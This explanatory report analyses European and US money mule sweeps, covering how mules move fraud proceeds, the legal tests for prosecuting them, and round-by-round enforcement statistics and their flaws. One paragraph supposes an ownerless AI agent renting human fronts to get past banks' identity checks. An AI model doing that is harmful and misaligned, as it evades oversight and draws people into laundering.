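# Money mule crackdowns in Europe and the United States: what a decade of results shows, and what it predicts for AI agents that rent human fronts

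## What is a money mule, and why do police go after mules?

A money mule is a person who receives money, in an account or in cash, and passes it on for someone else, usually for a fee or under a false pretext. The money generally comes from fraud. The victim's payment doesn't show the organiser's name, so investigators who trace it find the mule first. Some mules know what they are doing, while others have been deceived into thinking they have a job, a fiancé or a lottery prize.

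Police in Europe and the United States run periodic sweeps against mules. In the European Money Mule Action (EMMA), Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinates national police forces and banks. EMMA began with a single week in February 2016, according to Wired-Gov's *Europe-wide action targets money mule schemes* (2016). The American counterpart is the Money Mule Initiative, run by the Justice Department, the FBI, the Postal Inspection Service and other agencies. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Landmark Money Mule Initiative* compares the 2019 round with a similar effort the year before, so the American sweeps go back to 2018. Both programmes have reported thousands of mules in a single round. It is harder to say whether criminals then have fewer accounts to use, and the answer depends on what a mule contributes to a fraud.

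### Following one payment

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) works through a theft of $9,000. A thief logs in to somebody's online bank account with a stolen password and sends $9,000 to the mule's account as an ordinary bill payment. The mule waits for the money to clear, keeps $900 as commission and sends the other $8,100 to the thief through a money transfer service such as Western Union. To do this, the mule has to turn up in person, show identification and sign.

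When the account holder notices the unauthorised transfer and reports it promptly, the US Federal Reserve's Regulation E limits their loss to at most $50, and many banks waive even that. The bank refunds the customer and takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account. It can reverse this first transfer because the transfer never left the banking system, but nobody can reverse the second one, in which the mule sent the money on.

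| | Before anyone notices | After the refund and the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Florêncio and Herley call mules the true victims of password theft because the thief's gain equals the mule's loss. If the mule has no savings, the bank is left with a debt it may never collect. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), they guessed that banks recover about 30% from mules, based on a figure for fraudulent cheques.

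Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime, disputed this accounting, replying that the main victims were the owners of small and mid-sized businesses (jabenninghoff, 2012, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*). This was a fair objection, because Regulation E does not cover business accounts, and Florêncio and Herley themselves write that banks are reluctant to absorb those losses. The table also does not fit romance and lottery frauds, where the victim is talked into sending the money and so cannot call the transfer unauthorised.

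Fraudsters of that kind still want mules. Two US federal officials explain in a 2021 article for the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) that victims believe a story more readily when the money is to go to an American account or address. State benefit offices are also wary of paying into a foreign account. The European Banking Federation pointed out in a 2018 statement with Europol that a criminal who banks large sums under his own name attracts questions about where they came from. He therefore needs to use someone else's account, one with a clean history.

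A mule does not need a bank account. Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Warns Courier Cash Pickups Are Driving Crypto Scams*, reports that criminals behind crypto investment schemes now send couriers to collect cash, which avoids bank transfers. Espinoza (2024), in *The Grandparent Scam*, calls this technique "human layering" because the organiser puts people between himself and the victim, much as a launderer puts accounts between himself and the money. Her main case is from Ohio, where scammers who had threatened an 81-year-old man sent an Uber driver to pick up a package from him. The driver knew nothing of the fraud, but the man took her for one of the scammers and killed her. Prosecutors charged him with murder.

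### What the mule knows

*Money Mules*, a leaflet from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), groups mules by how much they know. Unwitting mules do not know they are part of a criminal scheme, and typically believe they are helping a partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff have cautioned them. Complicit mules know their role, and may open mule accounts at several banks, advertise their services or recruit others.

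The difference matters because a US prosecutor has to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the mule knew the activity was unlawful. The officials writing for NAAG describe this as slow and expensive work, particularly when the mule began as a fraud victim, and the fraudsters may keep using the mule during the investigation. They recommend matching the response to what the mule knew. An unwitting mule gets a letter warning that the transfers are helping a fraud and that continuing may have legal consequences. The mule signs for receipt, which makes it hard to plead ignorance in court about later transfers. If a mule carries on, or seems to have known more from the start, the government can ask a civil court to order them to stop. The officials recommend criminal charges only for mules who are complicit.

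Public warnings are much blunter. IC3 warns that mules face prison, a fine or community service "even if unwitting", and in Britain Report Fraud's *Money muling* warns that people can be prosecuted even if they didn't know where the money came from. In the United States, such warnings seem intended more to deter people than to describe what happens to mules. Nearly all the actions in the round that the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* announced in 2024 were letters.

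Mules also move from one degree of complicity to the next. If the fraudster's explanations get stranger, or the bank closes the account and explains why, a mule who was deceived at first has to decide whether to ignore the warning signs.

### Who recruits mules

Recruiters, also called herders, find and direct mules. Some are the fraudsters themselves, working online from abroad. Others are experienced mules, or friends and relatives of the people running the scheme. In a Missouri case described by the US Department of Justice, prosecutors allege that one man recruited college students to collect payments and open accounts, while two others handed out assignments and pay.

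Recruiters use a few old pretexts: a work-from-home job handling payments, an online romance, or a prize that requires help with a transfer. Europol's *Don’t Be a Money Mule*, a set of campaign posters, uses the line "I thought it was part of the job". IC3 names the elderly, college-aged students and recent immigrants as the groups that recruiters target. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, on the 2023 EMMA round, adds refugees from Ukraine, whom criminals forced to open accounts, and elderly people visited by impostors posing as bank officials.

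These people supply a legal identity that a bank will accept, and they need no computer skills. *Operazione “Emma 9” contro i muli del cybercrime*, from Italy's Polizia di Stato, defines a mule as someone who offers an identity for opening accounts and cards, knowingly or not, in return for a small profit.

### The bottleneck argument

Police go after mules partly because mules are easier to reach. The organisers are often abroad, where American police can seldom arrest them, while the mule lives in Ohio or New Jersey. The other reason is economic, as Florêncio and Herley argued in 2010.

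Suppose a bank refunds stolen money, but also lets customers send money with only a password, in a way that nobody can trace or reverse. A customer could move her savings to a second account of her own, claim that a thief had done it, and collect the refund. Customers would soon bankrupt the bank. A bank that promises refunds therefore has to keep password-only transfers reversible, and has to require something more, such as a personal appearance and a signature, before money leaves for good. So a thief who has only a password can move the money but cannot keep it.

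The thief could open an account under a false name, but it is easier to find someone who already has an account. US banks at the time required a government-issued identity document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, and they quickly froze accounts that received stolen money. Florêncio and Herley reckon that if each false account survived five transfers, the thief would need one for every five passwords he wanted to use. This part of the argument is now somewhat weaker, because customers can open accounts online and the European Banking Federation says that criminals have used AI to create fake identities that get past the checks.

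Stolen passwords are far more plentiful than mules. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers, Torpig, counted 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that pace. Krebs, who claims to have interviewed more than 150 mules, wrote that most of them handle a single transfer. At one transfer per mule, the thieves behind Torpig alone would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password they stole. Florêncio and Herley also quote a 2010 report from Cisco, the network equipment company, which put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity at perhaps 10,000 to 1.

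Sellers on underground markets also asked for no more than about 5% of the money in an account when they sold its stolen credentials, which they would not have done if emptying accounts were easy. The researchers argue that the supply of mules limits how much thieves can take, so stopping some credential theft may not reduce losses. Their 2010 paper concluded that the only effective way to reduce online fraud was to make recruiting mules even harder.

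That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Cisco's ratio is an upper guess. The market prices are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley know of no published account of anyone seeing a completed sale. Their still earlier work attributed the low prices to cheating among sellers, which would lower prices whether or not mules were scarce. The 2011 paper is more careful than its predecessor and names banks' own fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. It also covers only thefts from US consumers' accounts. The claim about needing a person who can sign for the money holds up well, but asking prices from the 2000s do not establish how scarce such people are.

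### What if mules are easy to replace?

Even if mules are scarce, they make a poor target if criminals can quickly replace them. The bottleneck argument itself gives reason to worry about this, because if most mules handle only one transfer, the gang has usually finished with a mule by the time police identify them from it. If a group needs 100 new mules a month, police could stop a month's business by reaching the next hundred before their first transfer, but identifying last month's hundred would not disrupt it. The officials writing for NAAG also say that the number of people acting as mules in the United States "dwarfs" the resources of local, state and federal agencies.

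If replacing a mule cost nothing, mules would not be scarce, and the thief in the example would have no reason to give up $900 of his $9,000. Recruiting takes time and persuasion, and a new mule may keep the money or have the account frozen before it earns the thief anything. Sweeps can therefore still be worthwhile despite the objection, but they have to make the next mule slower or more expensive to find, and a count of past mules cannot show whether they do.

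An ownerless AI agent is an AI system that runs and spends money with no person or company directing it or answering for it. It has no legal identity, so it cannot pass a bank's identity checks, known as "Know Your Customer" checks, as itself. Unless it forged an identity, it would need a human front to lend it a name and an account, which is very close to what a mule does for a fraudster.

### Four tests for a crackdown

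A sweep could do good in four ways, and each calls for its own evidence.

- It could remove mules, leaving criminals with fewer people and accounts to use. The number of mules that police identify is weak evidence of this, because it goes up when police and banks look harder as well as when there are more mules to find.
- It could deter the mules it catches. To know that, someone has to check months later whether the people who received a letter or a charge have gone back to moving money.
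- It could deter others, who hear of the arrests or see the posters and turn the offer down. Success here should show up as trouble for recruiters, for instance in higher commissions or slower recruitment, and police are badly placed to observe either.
- It could expose organisers, if mules' messages and accounts lead investigators upwards. EMMA took this up early: AEB's *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017), from the Spanish banking association, describes the third round as a shift towards the organisers as well as the mules, and by the seventh, in 2021, investigators were also looking for the sources of the money, according to the European Banking Federation. An unwitting mule who knows the recruiter only as a voice on the phone may have very little to give them.

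## What did Europe's money mule operations do and report?

Published results cover nine rounds of EMMA, from February 2016 to November 2023. In those rounds, participating police forces identified about 49,300 money mules and made about 6,500 arrests. They identified nearly 700 mules in the first round, which lasted five days, and 10,759 in the ninth, which ran in three separate months of 2023.

Between 2016 and 2023, the operation grew from eight named countries and about 70 banks to 26 countries and more than 2,800 financial institutions, and the participants changed what they counted. The fifteenfold rise in identified mules over that period therefore doesn't reliably measure growth in the number of mules or improvement in how well police caught them. The total of 49,300 may also include some people more than once, because nobody has published how many mules turned up in more than one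 round.

### How a round works

The Netherlands leads EMMA. According to Wired-Gov, it started as a pilot modelled on an operation that Dutch police, prosecutors and banks had run at home. EMMA is part of EMPACT, the European Multidisciplinary Platform Against Criminal Threats, through which EU countries choose crimes to tackle together over several years and draw up a plan for each. The European Banking Federation says EMPACT paid for the ninth round but doesn't give the amount.

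Europol started EMMA with the European Banking Federation and Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders. For the first round, Europol and Eurojust held three meetings in The Hague to discuss how each country dealt with mules. During the action weeks of 2016 and 2017, Europol ran a command post where staff checked incoming data against its databases. By 2017, Eurojust also had a coordination centre for prosecutors and judges. According to AEB, one use of the centre was to speed up European Investigation Orders, which a court or prosecutor in one EU country sends to have evidence gathered in another.

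Most cases start when a bank notices a payment that looks like fraud and reports it to the national police. Police can also ask banks to look into people they already suspect, according to Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021). They use this information to work out who is moving money for whom, then decide case by case whether to arrest someone, search a house, seize money or just hold an interview. Europol's analysts look for links between cases in different countries, because some mules travel abroad to open accounts for the gang to use later, often with false documents.

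Each country has its own arrangements. Italian police built an online platform, OF2CEN, on which banks share information about fraudulent payments with investigators. In round 3, the police used it to block 32 transfers worth just over €150,000, according to the Polizia di Stato's *Operazione "Emma 3" contro i "muli" del cybercrime*. In Australia, a cybercrime centre led by the federal police coordinates arrests by the state and territory forces. In round 9, Australian police charged 18 people and victims got back more than $2.6 million, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Eighteen Australians arrested, millions in stolen cash returned to victims*.

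At the end of each round, Europol and its partners announce the results and start the #DontBeAMule campaign at about the same time, so the arrest figures also serve as the campaign's opening news. The campaign explains how recruiters work and what can happen to mules. Its material was available in 19 languages in 2017, 25 in 2018 and 26 in 2022. National police forces and banks distributed it through their own channels.

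The international totals are sums of the figures national forces send in, and announcements of the same round can differ. On 2 December 2020 the European Banking Federation's *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown* (2020) gave the results of round 6, including 227 recruiters and 1,529 investigations. The Polizia di Stato's *Operazione alto impatto della Polizia Postale in 26 paesi*, published the same day, gave lower totals of about 3,876 mules, 212 recruiters and 1,300 investigations. The Italian police had probably used an earlier tally, before some countries had sent in their final figures. But both announcements put the losses prevented at €33.5 million, so either the late cases involved no money or nobody updated the estimate.

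### The results, round by round

A dash means that the participants published no figure.

| Round | Dates | Countries | Institutions | Mules identified | Recruiters | Arrests | Investigations | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–26 Feb 2016 | 8 named, plus others | over 70 | nearly 700 | – | 81 | – | – |
| 2 | 14–18 Nov 2016 | 17 | 106 | 580 | – | 178 | – | – (€23m lost) |
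| 3 | 20–24 Nov 2017 | 26 | 257 | 766 | 59 | 159 | – | – (almost €31m lost) |
| 4 | Sep–Nov 2018 | 30 | over 300 | 1,504 | 140 | 168 | 837 | €36.1m |
| 5 | Sep–Nov 2019 | 31 | over 650 | 3,833 | 386 | 228 | 1,025 | €12.9m |
| 6 | Sep–Nov 2020 | 26 | over 500 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | 1,529 | €33.5m |
| 7 | 15 Sep–30 Nov 2021 | 27 | about 400 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 2,503 | €67.5m |
| 8 | mid-Sep–end Nov 2022 | 25 | about 1,800 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 1,648 | €17.5m |
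| 9 | June, Oct and Nov 2023 | 26 | 2,822 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 4,659 | €32m |

Sources give different numbers of participating countries for round 9. The European Banking Federation lists 26, and EMPACT's own results for 2023 give 27. The Polizia di Stato's *EMMA 9* names 28, adding Lithuania and Switzerland to the Federation's list. Some of the arrest figures are provisional. The Spanish Banking Association's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023) reports 1,013 arrests "so far" in round 9, and Eurojust used the same words for the 168 arrests in round 4. Nobody seems to have published a final count for either round.

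A bigger problem is that the announcements do not define an identified mule. The term could mean someone whom police have interviewed and linked to a stolen payment, or only the name on an account that a bank has reported. Police interviewed 198 suspects in round 1, 380 in round 2 and 409 in round 3. In rounds 2 and 3 that was more than half the number of mules identified. The published results for later rounds include no interview figures, so it is unclear whether police ever contacted most of the 18,351 people identified in round 7.

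### What the losses were

The amounts in the last column don't all measure the same thing. EU Reporter's *#DontBeAMule* (2016) gives €23 million as the losses reported in round 2, and Reuters' *Police arrest 178 in Europe-wide money laundering crackdown* describes the same sum as stolen funds that police had identified. AEB's figure of almost €31 million for round 3 is also a total of losses. From round 4 onwards, participants instead reported losses they said they had prevented. The figures of €23 million, €31 million and €36.1 million therefore don't show a rising trend, because only the last one counts prevented losses.

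The wording stays loose in later reports. Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) first says police "prevented" €17.5 million from being laundered, then lists the same sum as "intercepted". The Portugal News (2022) reported that Portuguese police referred to precautionary measures that had avoided the loss of that sum. For round 9, EMPACT put the prevented losses at €32 million and noted that this money was "not seized".

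These words describe different events. If a bank stops a payment before it leaves the victim's account, the victim loses nothing. If police freeze the money after it reaches the mule, they have intercepted it and may be able to return it. If money is seized, the state holds it. None of the announcements includes the method used to estimate prevented losses, or an estimate of how much the banks would have stopped anyway. Banks block suspicious payments all year, so they would surely have stopped some of the €32 million without the operation.

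The estimates also vary between rounds in a way that is hard to explain by changes in crime. The estimated loss prevented per reported fraudulent transaction was about €1,700 in round 5, €9,600 in round 7 and €3,000 in round 9. The cases may have been different, since round 7 included frauds in which criminals deceive companies into large payments. The Australian figure is easier to interpret than any of the European ones because it measures money returned to victims.

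### Arrests and recruiters

Police do not arrest most of the mules EMMA identifies. They made about 10 arrests for every 100 mules identified in round 7, 28 in round 8 and 9 in round 9. These ratios compare total arrests with total mules identified, and the people arrested may not all have been mules.

The announcements' wording about arrests is careless. Europol's announcement of round 8 calls the 2,469 people arrested "money mules" in its headline and its list of results, but "individuals" in the paragraph between them. The Paypers' *Europol, Eurojust, EBF step up their efforts to crack down* (2019) reads as if all 228 arrests in round 5 were of recruiters. Eurojust's *Over 1 500 money mules identified in worldwide money laundering sting* (2018) states in its summary that police identified 140 organisers, but further down it states that police arrested them. If police did arrest all 140,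 and the 168 arrests are a separate figure, round 4 had 308 arrests. The European Banking Federation's headline for round 9 reads "jail time for 1013 money mules", though these people had only been arrested. None of the nine announcements gives the number of convictions.

National practice also affects the ratio of arrests to mules. In round 3, Italian police identified 37 mules, arrested 32 of them and reported the other five to prosecutors. That is 86 arrests per 100 mules, against about 17 per 100 in all the other countries together. Italy had 5% of the mules that year but a fifth of the arrests. In round 8, Portuguese police identified 262 mules and questioned 64 people as defendants, whom Europol's total may or may not count as arrested. Europol did not explain why arrests rose from 10 per 100 mules to 28 in a single year. Police may have got tougher, or countries that arrest people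 readily may have supplied more of the cases.

Recruiters should be more valuable to catch than mules, since one recruiter can direct many mules. But police identified only 23% more recruiters in round 9 than in round 5 (474, up from 386), while the number of mules nearly tripled. This is disappointing for an operation that has claimed since 2017 to target organisers too, though it might only mean that police had become much better at spotting mules and no worse at finding recruiters. Apart from the contradictory sentences about rounds 4 and 5, the announcements don't distinguish recruiters whom police arrested from those they only identified.

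### Did police find more mules because they looked harder?

The ratios below compare the number of mules with the number of institutions, arrests and reported transactions. They use the rounded figures where the participants gave no exact ones.

| Round | Mules per institution | Arrests per 100 mules | Fraudulent transactions per 100 mules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 31 | – |
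| 3 | 3 | 21 | 224 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 1,754 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 196 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 123 |
| 7 | 46 | 10 | 38 |
| 8 | 5 | 28 | 47 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 100 |

A mule appears in these figures only if a bank or the police notice something and an officer then has time to follow it up. The count can therefore rise even if the number of mules stays the same or falls. Suppose 100,000 people act as mules in each of two years. If banks and police notice 4% of them in the first year and 10% in the second, after more banks have joined and the police have assigned more officers, the count rises from 4,000 to 10,000. Even if the number of mules fell by a third in the second year, noticing 10% of them would still raise the count to over 6,000.

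EMMA's effort grew in several ways, though not all at once. The number of countries rose quickly in the first two years and has stayed between 25 and 31 since, so it cannot explain why EMMA found seven times as many mules in round 9 as in round 4. The operational period increased from a week to about three months in 2018 and stayed near that. The number of participating institutions was more than nine times as high in round 9 as in round 4. On those numbers alone, the growth in participating institutions would be enough to explain the rise in mules found since 2018.

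The number of mules found did not rise in proportion to the length of a round. Police found about 153 mules a day in the action week of 2017. At that rate they would have found around 14,000 in the three months of round 4, but they found 1,504. The action weeks probably collected the results of several months' work, which forces had saved up. The European Banking Federation called round 6 a "yearlong operation", although the round's results cover September to November. So the dates in the table show when police made arrests and counted mules, but they may have done the investigating earlier.

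Dividing by the number of institutions is only a crude correction for this, because a bank with millions of customers counts the same as a small savings bank. The first to join may well have been large banks with many mules among their customers. If smaller ones joined later, the number of mules per institution would fall without any change in crime. It is also unclear what the institutions did. About 1,800 of them supported round 8, in which police identified 4,089 fraudulent transactions, a little over two per institution in two and a half months. In round 7 it was about 17 per institution. Many of the 1,800 probably reported nothing and may have helped only with the campaign.

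Round 4 suggests that the transaction figures depend heavily on how each bank counts. It reported 26,376 transactions, more than twice the total of any other round, or 17 to 18 per mule. Either a few mules made a very large number of transactions that autumn, or some banks counted every small card payment. The second explanation is more likely because the prevented loss was about €1,400 per transaction, the lowest of any round.

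### The jump in 2021

In round 7, police identified 18,351 mules, four and a half times as many as the year before. Europol did not explain the increase, and the number fell by half the next year. Round 7 accounts for 37% of all the mules that EMMA has identified.

None of the obvious causes explains the rise in the number of mules. The operational period was slightly shorter than in 2020, only one more country took part, and the number of supporting institutions fell from over 500 to about 400. Reported transactions rose by about 40%, much less than the number of mules did.

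The lists of participants show that Colombia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Germany took part in round 7 but not round 6. The first three stayed for rounds 8 and 9, when the totals were far lower. Germany is not listed for those rounds, so it is the only one of the four whose participation matches the rise and fall in the totals. But German police had also taken part in rounds 2 to 5, and in round 5 the total for all 31 countries was 3,833. Germany could explain the jump only if it had counted very differently in 2021, and there are no published German figures to check this against.

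Round 7 also had only 38 transactions for every 100 mules, although a mule who has moved money must have had at least one. Police in Italy found 2.6 transactions for each mule that year, and at that rate 7,000 transactions would have led to about 2,700 mules. Most of the 18,351 must have come from somewhere other than the payments that banks reported during the round. Police might have added people from older investigations, or a bank might have handed over a list of accounts it had already closed.

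This can't be the full explanation, because arrests also rose from 422 to 1,803 and prevented losses doubled, which an old list of names would not have produced. Most likely, police did more in 2021 and one or more countries also began to count mules more generously, but we can't tell how much each contributed. Round 7 is therefore unsuitable as the baseline for a trend. The number of mules identified in 2023 was 41% below the round 7 figure but 167% above the figure from the year before round 7.

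### Italy's own figures

Italy's figures avoid some of these problems because the same police force, the Polizia di Stato, did the counting each time. It has published Italian results for round 3 and for rounds 5 to 9. The earlier results are in *Operazione "Emma 3"*, *Operazione alto Impatto "EMMA 5" contro i money mules* (2019) and the announcement of round 6. The results for 2021 and 2022 are in *EMMA 7* and *Operazione "Emma 8"*.

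| Round | Mules identified in Italy | Fraudulent transactions | Transactions per mule | Italy's share of all identified mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2017) | 37 | 32 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 5 (2019) | 170 | 374 | 2.2 | 4% |
| 6 (2020) | 257 | 744 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 7 (2021) | 356 | 922 | 2.6 | 2% |
| 8 (2022) | 653 | 1,340 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 9 (2023) | 879 | 2,729 | 3.1 | 8% |

The Italian numbers rose every year. The number of mules grew by 39% in 2021 and by another 83% in 2022, without the spike and fall in EMMA's totals, so whatever caused the jump in round 7 did not happen in Italy. Transactions per mule have also stayed between 2.1 and 3.1 since 2019, which suggests that Italian police kept counting in roughly the same way. The Italian series is the better guide to how EMMA's results developed, although it covers only a small part of them.

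The number of mules found in Italy increased fivefold from round 5 to round 9. Each Italian operation lasted about three months, so longer searches don't explain the increase. Italian police took it as a sign of a worsening problem, and in 2020 called it worrying. They may be right, but their effort probably wasn't constant either. They used 180 officers in round 3 and 210 in round 5, but did not publish the number for later rounds or how many Italian banks took part. If more banks were using the OF2CEN platform each year, and using it better, police would have found more mules without any increase in crime.

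The number of mules identified in Italy did not fall after repeated rounds of EMMA. If police had searched equally hard each year and EMMA had removed mules faster than recruiters replaced them, the count should eventually have fallen. The rise could reasonably be explained by police searching harder, but in that case it isn't evidence that the programme succeeded or failed.

In the Italian announcements, as in Europol's, the money figures measure different things in different rounds. Police reported recovering €3.5 million in round 5, €3.6 million in round 6 and €11.5 million in round 7. For rounds 8 and 9 they instead reported preventing frauds worth about €5.3 million and over €6 million, respectively. They also put total losses in round 7 at about €19 million, so readers can compare what police recovered with what criminals took. Europol published no such comparison for the round as a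 whole.

In round 8, Portuguese police identified 262 mules and 349 bank accounts. Portugal has about a sixth of Italy's population, and it found more than twice as many mules per person as Italy did. Portugal may have more mules for its size, or its police may have looked harder or counted more loosely. We can't tell which from a single year's figures.

### What has happened since 2023

Europol and its partners announced the results of round 9 on 4 December 2023. Until then, EMMA had run a round every year, and two in 2016. Since then, no one appears to have published results for a tenth round or announced that EMMA has ended.

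The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from EMPACT's annual results. EMMA has been part of EMPACT's plan against online fraud since 2022, so those results should include any new round. In 2023, EMMA accounted for 1,013 of the 1,018 arrests reported under online fraud and 4,659 of the 6,269 investigations. The other five arrests came from an operation around sporting events.

EMPACT's results for 2025 look very different. They list 11 arrests and 17 investigations under online fraud for the whole year. They do not mention EMMA, even among the joint action days, which are large operations that many countries carry out together. The plan against money laundering, where mule cases might also be counted, had 211 arrests and 13 investigations. Both arrest totals are too small to include an EMMA round with a thousand arrests.

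It is therefore very unlikely that a round on the scale of 2023 took place within EMPACT in 2025. This does not prove that EMMA stopped, because the country leading each plan supplies the figures and may have left something out. Participants could also have run a smaller operation outside EMPACT, or national forces could have continued on their own without a joint announcement. There is even less evidence for 2024, and it is not known whether a round took place that year.

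If EMMA did end, the reason is also unclear. Governments may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble, but money or staff may just as well have gone to another priority. Large international operations against fraud have continued. Between January and April 2026, Interpol coordinated an operation in 97 countries in which police arrested 5,811 people and intercepted $293 million, according to *Interpol* (2026) by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. The operation covered both the frauds and the laundering of their proceeds, so some of the people arrested may have been mules.

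## What did the US money mule sweeps do and report?

Between October 2018 and May 2024, US agencies completed six rounds of the Money Mule Initiative and reported about 15,000 actions against mules. Roughly 14,400 were letters warning people that they were helping a fraud, and prosecutors charged a little over 150 people. Any effect the programme had therefore came mostly from the letters.

### How agents find and sort mules

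From the second round onwards, the FBI, the US Postal Inspection Service and the Consumer Protection Branch of the Justice Department's Civil Division coordinated the work. Postal inspectors are suited to it because many victims send cash or cheques by mail. Other agencies joined when a fraud fell within their field. For example, the Labor Department's inspector general took part in 2020, when fraudsters were stealing unemployment benefits. The first round lasted about six weeks, and the next four two to three months each. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 rounds ran at the same time as EMMA.

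Investigators find many mules through banks, which report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. James Barnacle, head of the FBI's money laundering unit, explained at a conference how the FBI chose its first targets (Bethencourt 2019). It searched the reports from the three months before 1 October 2018 for the term "money mule" and found 6,000 suspects. It kept only those whom at least five institutions had flagged. These suspects held several accounts and had moved $1.7 million on average. FBI agents visited about 300 people and asked each up to 40 questions, to learn whether they knew the transfers were illegal and who ended up with the money.

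These mules were unusually busy, unlike the ones Krebs described, who handle a single transfer. Later rounds must have started from a longer list or used a lower threshold, because the letters sent in 2021 would have covered more than three-quarters of the original 6,000 suspects. Barnacle said the FBI would review a full year of bank reports for the second round.

Agents then chose how to deal with each person based on the evidence against them, according to the Justice Department's *Money Mule Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018). Most people got a letter, as the officials writing for NAAG later recommended, and a smaller number faced a civil or administrative action to make them stop. Postal inspectors filed 14 such administrative actions in 2020. On about 30 occasions that year, agents also seized property, including a 2019 Lamborghini, or helped victims get money back, according to the Justice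 Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against Approximately 2,300 Money Mules*. If agents believed a mule knew about the fraud, they could get a search warrant to look for proof, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Justice Department's announcements describe what defendants did and rarely name the statute. The main federal law on money laundering is section 1956 of Title 18 of the US Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. To convict a mule under it, a prosecutor usually has to prove three things:

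- The money really came from one of the crimes that the statute lists, which include mail fraud and wire fraud.
- The mule knew that the money came from some kind of felony, though not necessarily which kind.
- The mule either meant to help the crime along or knew that the transfer was designed to hide where the money came from or whose it was.

Section 1957 is simpler. It covers transactions of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds through a bank or similar business, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone was trying to hide anything. But the mule must still have known that the money came from crime. Prosecutors can also charge the mule with conspiracy to commit the fraud itself or with aiding and abetting it, but they then have to prove that the mule knowingly joined in. They charged three people arrested in Florida in August 2026 with conspiracy to commit mail fraud, according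 to WFTV's *3 arrested in alleged fraud scheme targeting elderly victims in Orlando* (2026). In that case, 28 known victims had been told to send cash, cheques or money orders to post office boxes around Orlando.

A mule can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth. Under the test the US Supreme Court set in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person is "willfully blind" if they believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness isn't enough. An elderly woman who sincerely thinks she is helping her fiancé with a payment meets neither part of the test, even if her story sounds foolish to a jury.

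A New Hampshire case, separate from the sweeps, illustrates what deliberate steps can look like. The defendant sold bitcoin for dollars professionally. According to the Justice Department's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), he disabled the identity checks on his bitcoin kiosks, made sure customers did not tell him what they did with their bitcoin, and had them tell banks their deposits were church donations. A jury convicted him of conspiring to launder money. The court sentenced him to eight years in prison, fined him $40,000 and ordered him to repay more than $3.5 million to 29 victims.

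Someone who honestly does not know that the money comes from crime has not committed money laundering under either section. The announcement of the 2021 round, like IC3's warning to unwitting mules, did not make this clear. In it, the FBI's Brian Turner warned that acting as a mule is punishable "even if you don't know you're committing a crime". He was right if he meant that ignorance of the law is no excuse.

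A mule who has signed for a warning letter will find it harder to claim ignorance about later transfers. But the letter doesn't prove the mule knew, since a skilled fraudster may persuade them that the agents made a mistake.

Prosecutors have used letters in this way at least once. In February 2023 they charged a California woman who had received one in 2019, according to The Register, a technology news site. Prosecutors say she took in more than $1.8 million from fraud victims and opened 11 accounts at seven banks or other institutions. Prosecutors in Nebraska charged two more people who had allegedly kept helping a lottery fraud despite warnings from police. The Justice Department's announcement came before any verdict.

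### The results, round by round

The table shows what the Justice Department reported for each round. The figures for 2021 come mainly from the department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Targets Fraud Facilitators, Doubling Last Year’s Enforcement*, and those for the fifth round from its *U.S. Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds* (2023). For 2020, the numbers of people charged and civil actions come from Romance Scams Now's *Money Mules Initiative by the United States Department of Justice*, which seems to be a copy of an official text. A dash means no national figure is available.

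| Round | Announced | Mules or actions | Letters | Letters as a share of the total | Civil or administrative actions | People charged | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 Nov 2018 | over 400 | 300 | 75% | over 25 | over 10 | – |
| 2 | early Dec 2019 | over 600 | over 500 | 83% | – | over 30 | – |
| 3 | 2 Dec 2020 | about 2,300 | about 2,000 | 87% | over 30 | 35 | – |
| 4 | 3 Dec 2021 | 4,750 | about 4,670 | 98% | 11 | over 30 | nearly $3.7m |
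| 5 | 22 May 2023 | over 4,000 | over 4,000 | about 99% | 12 | over 25 | – |
| 6 | 10 May 2024 | over 3,000 | about 2,970 | 99% | – | over 20 | – |

The shares are approximate because most of the totals are rounded. For round 5, the Justice Department gave "over 4,000" both for all actions and for letters alone, so the 99% is based on the assumption that the only other actions were the 12 civil or administrative ones and the 25 or so charges. Sources also differ on some rounds. Riley, in *The Justice Department is ramping up its crackdown on money mules*, puts the 2021 total at 4,757. Bethencourt, citing a March 2019 announcement, gives as many as 600 mules for the first round, perhaps because agents carried on after November. The Justice Department still gave about 400 when it later compared the rounds.

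No round finished in 2022. The fifth came almost 18 months after the fourth, and with it the programme moved from autumn to spring.

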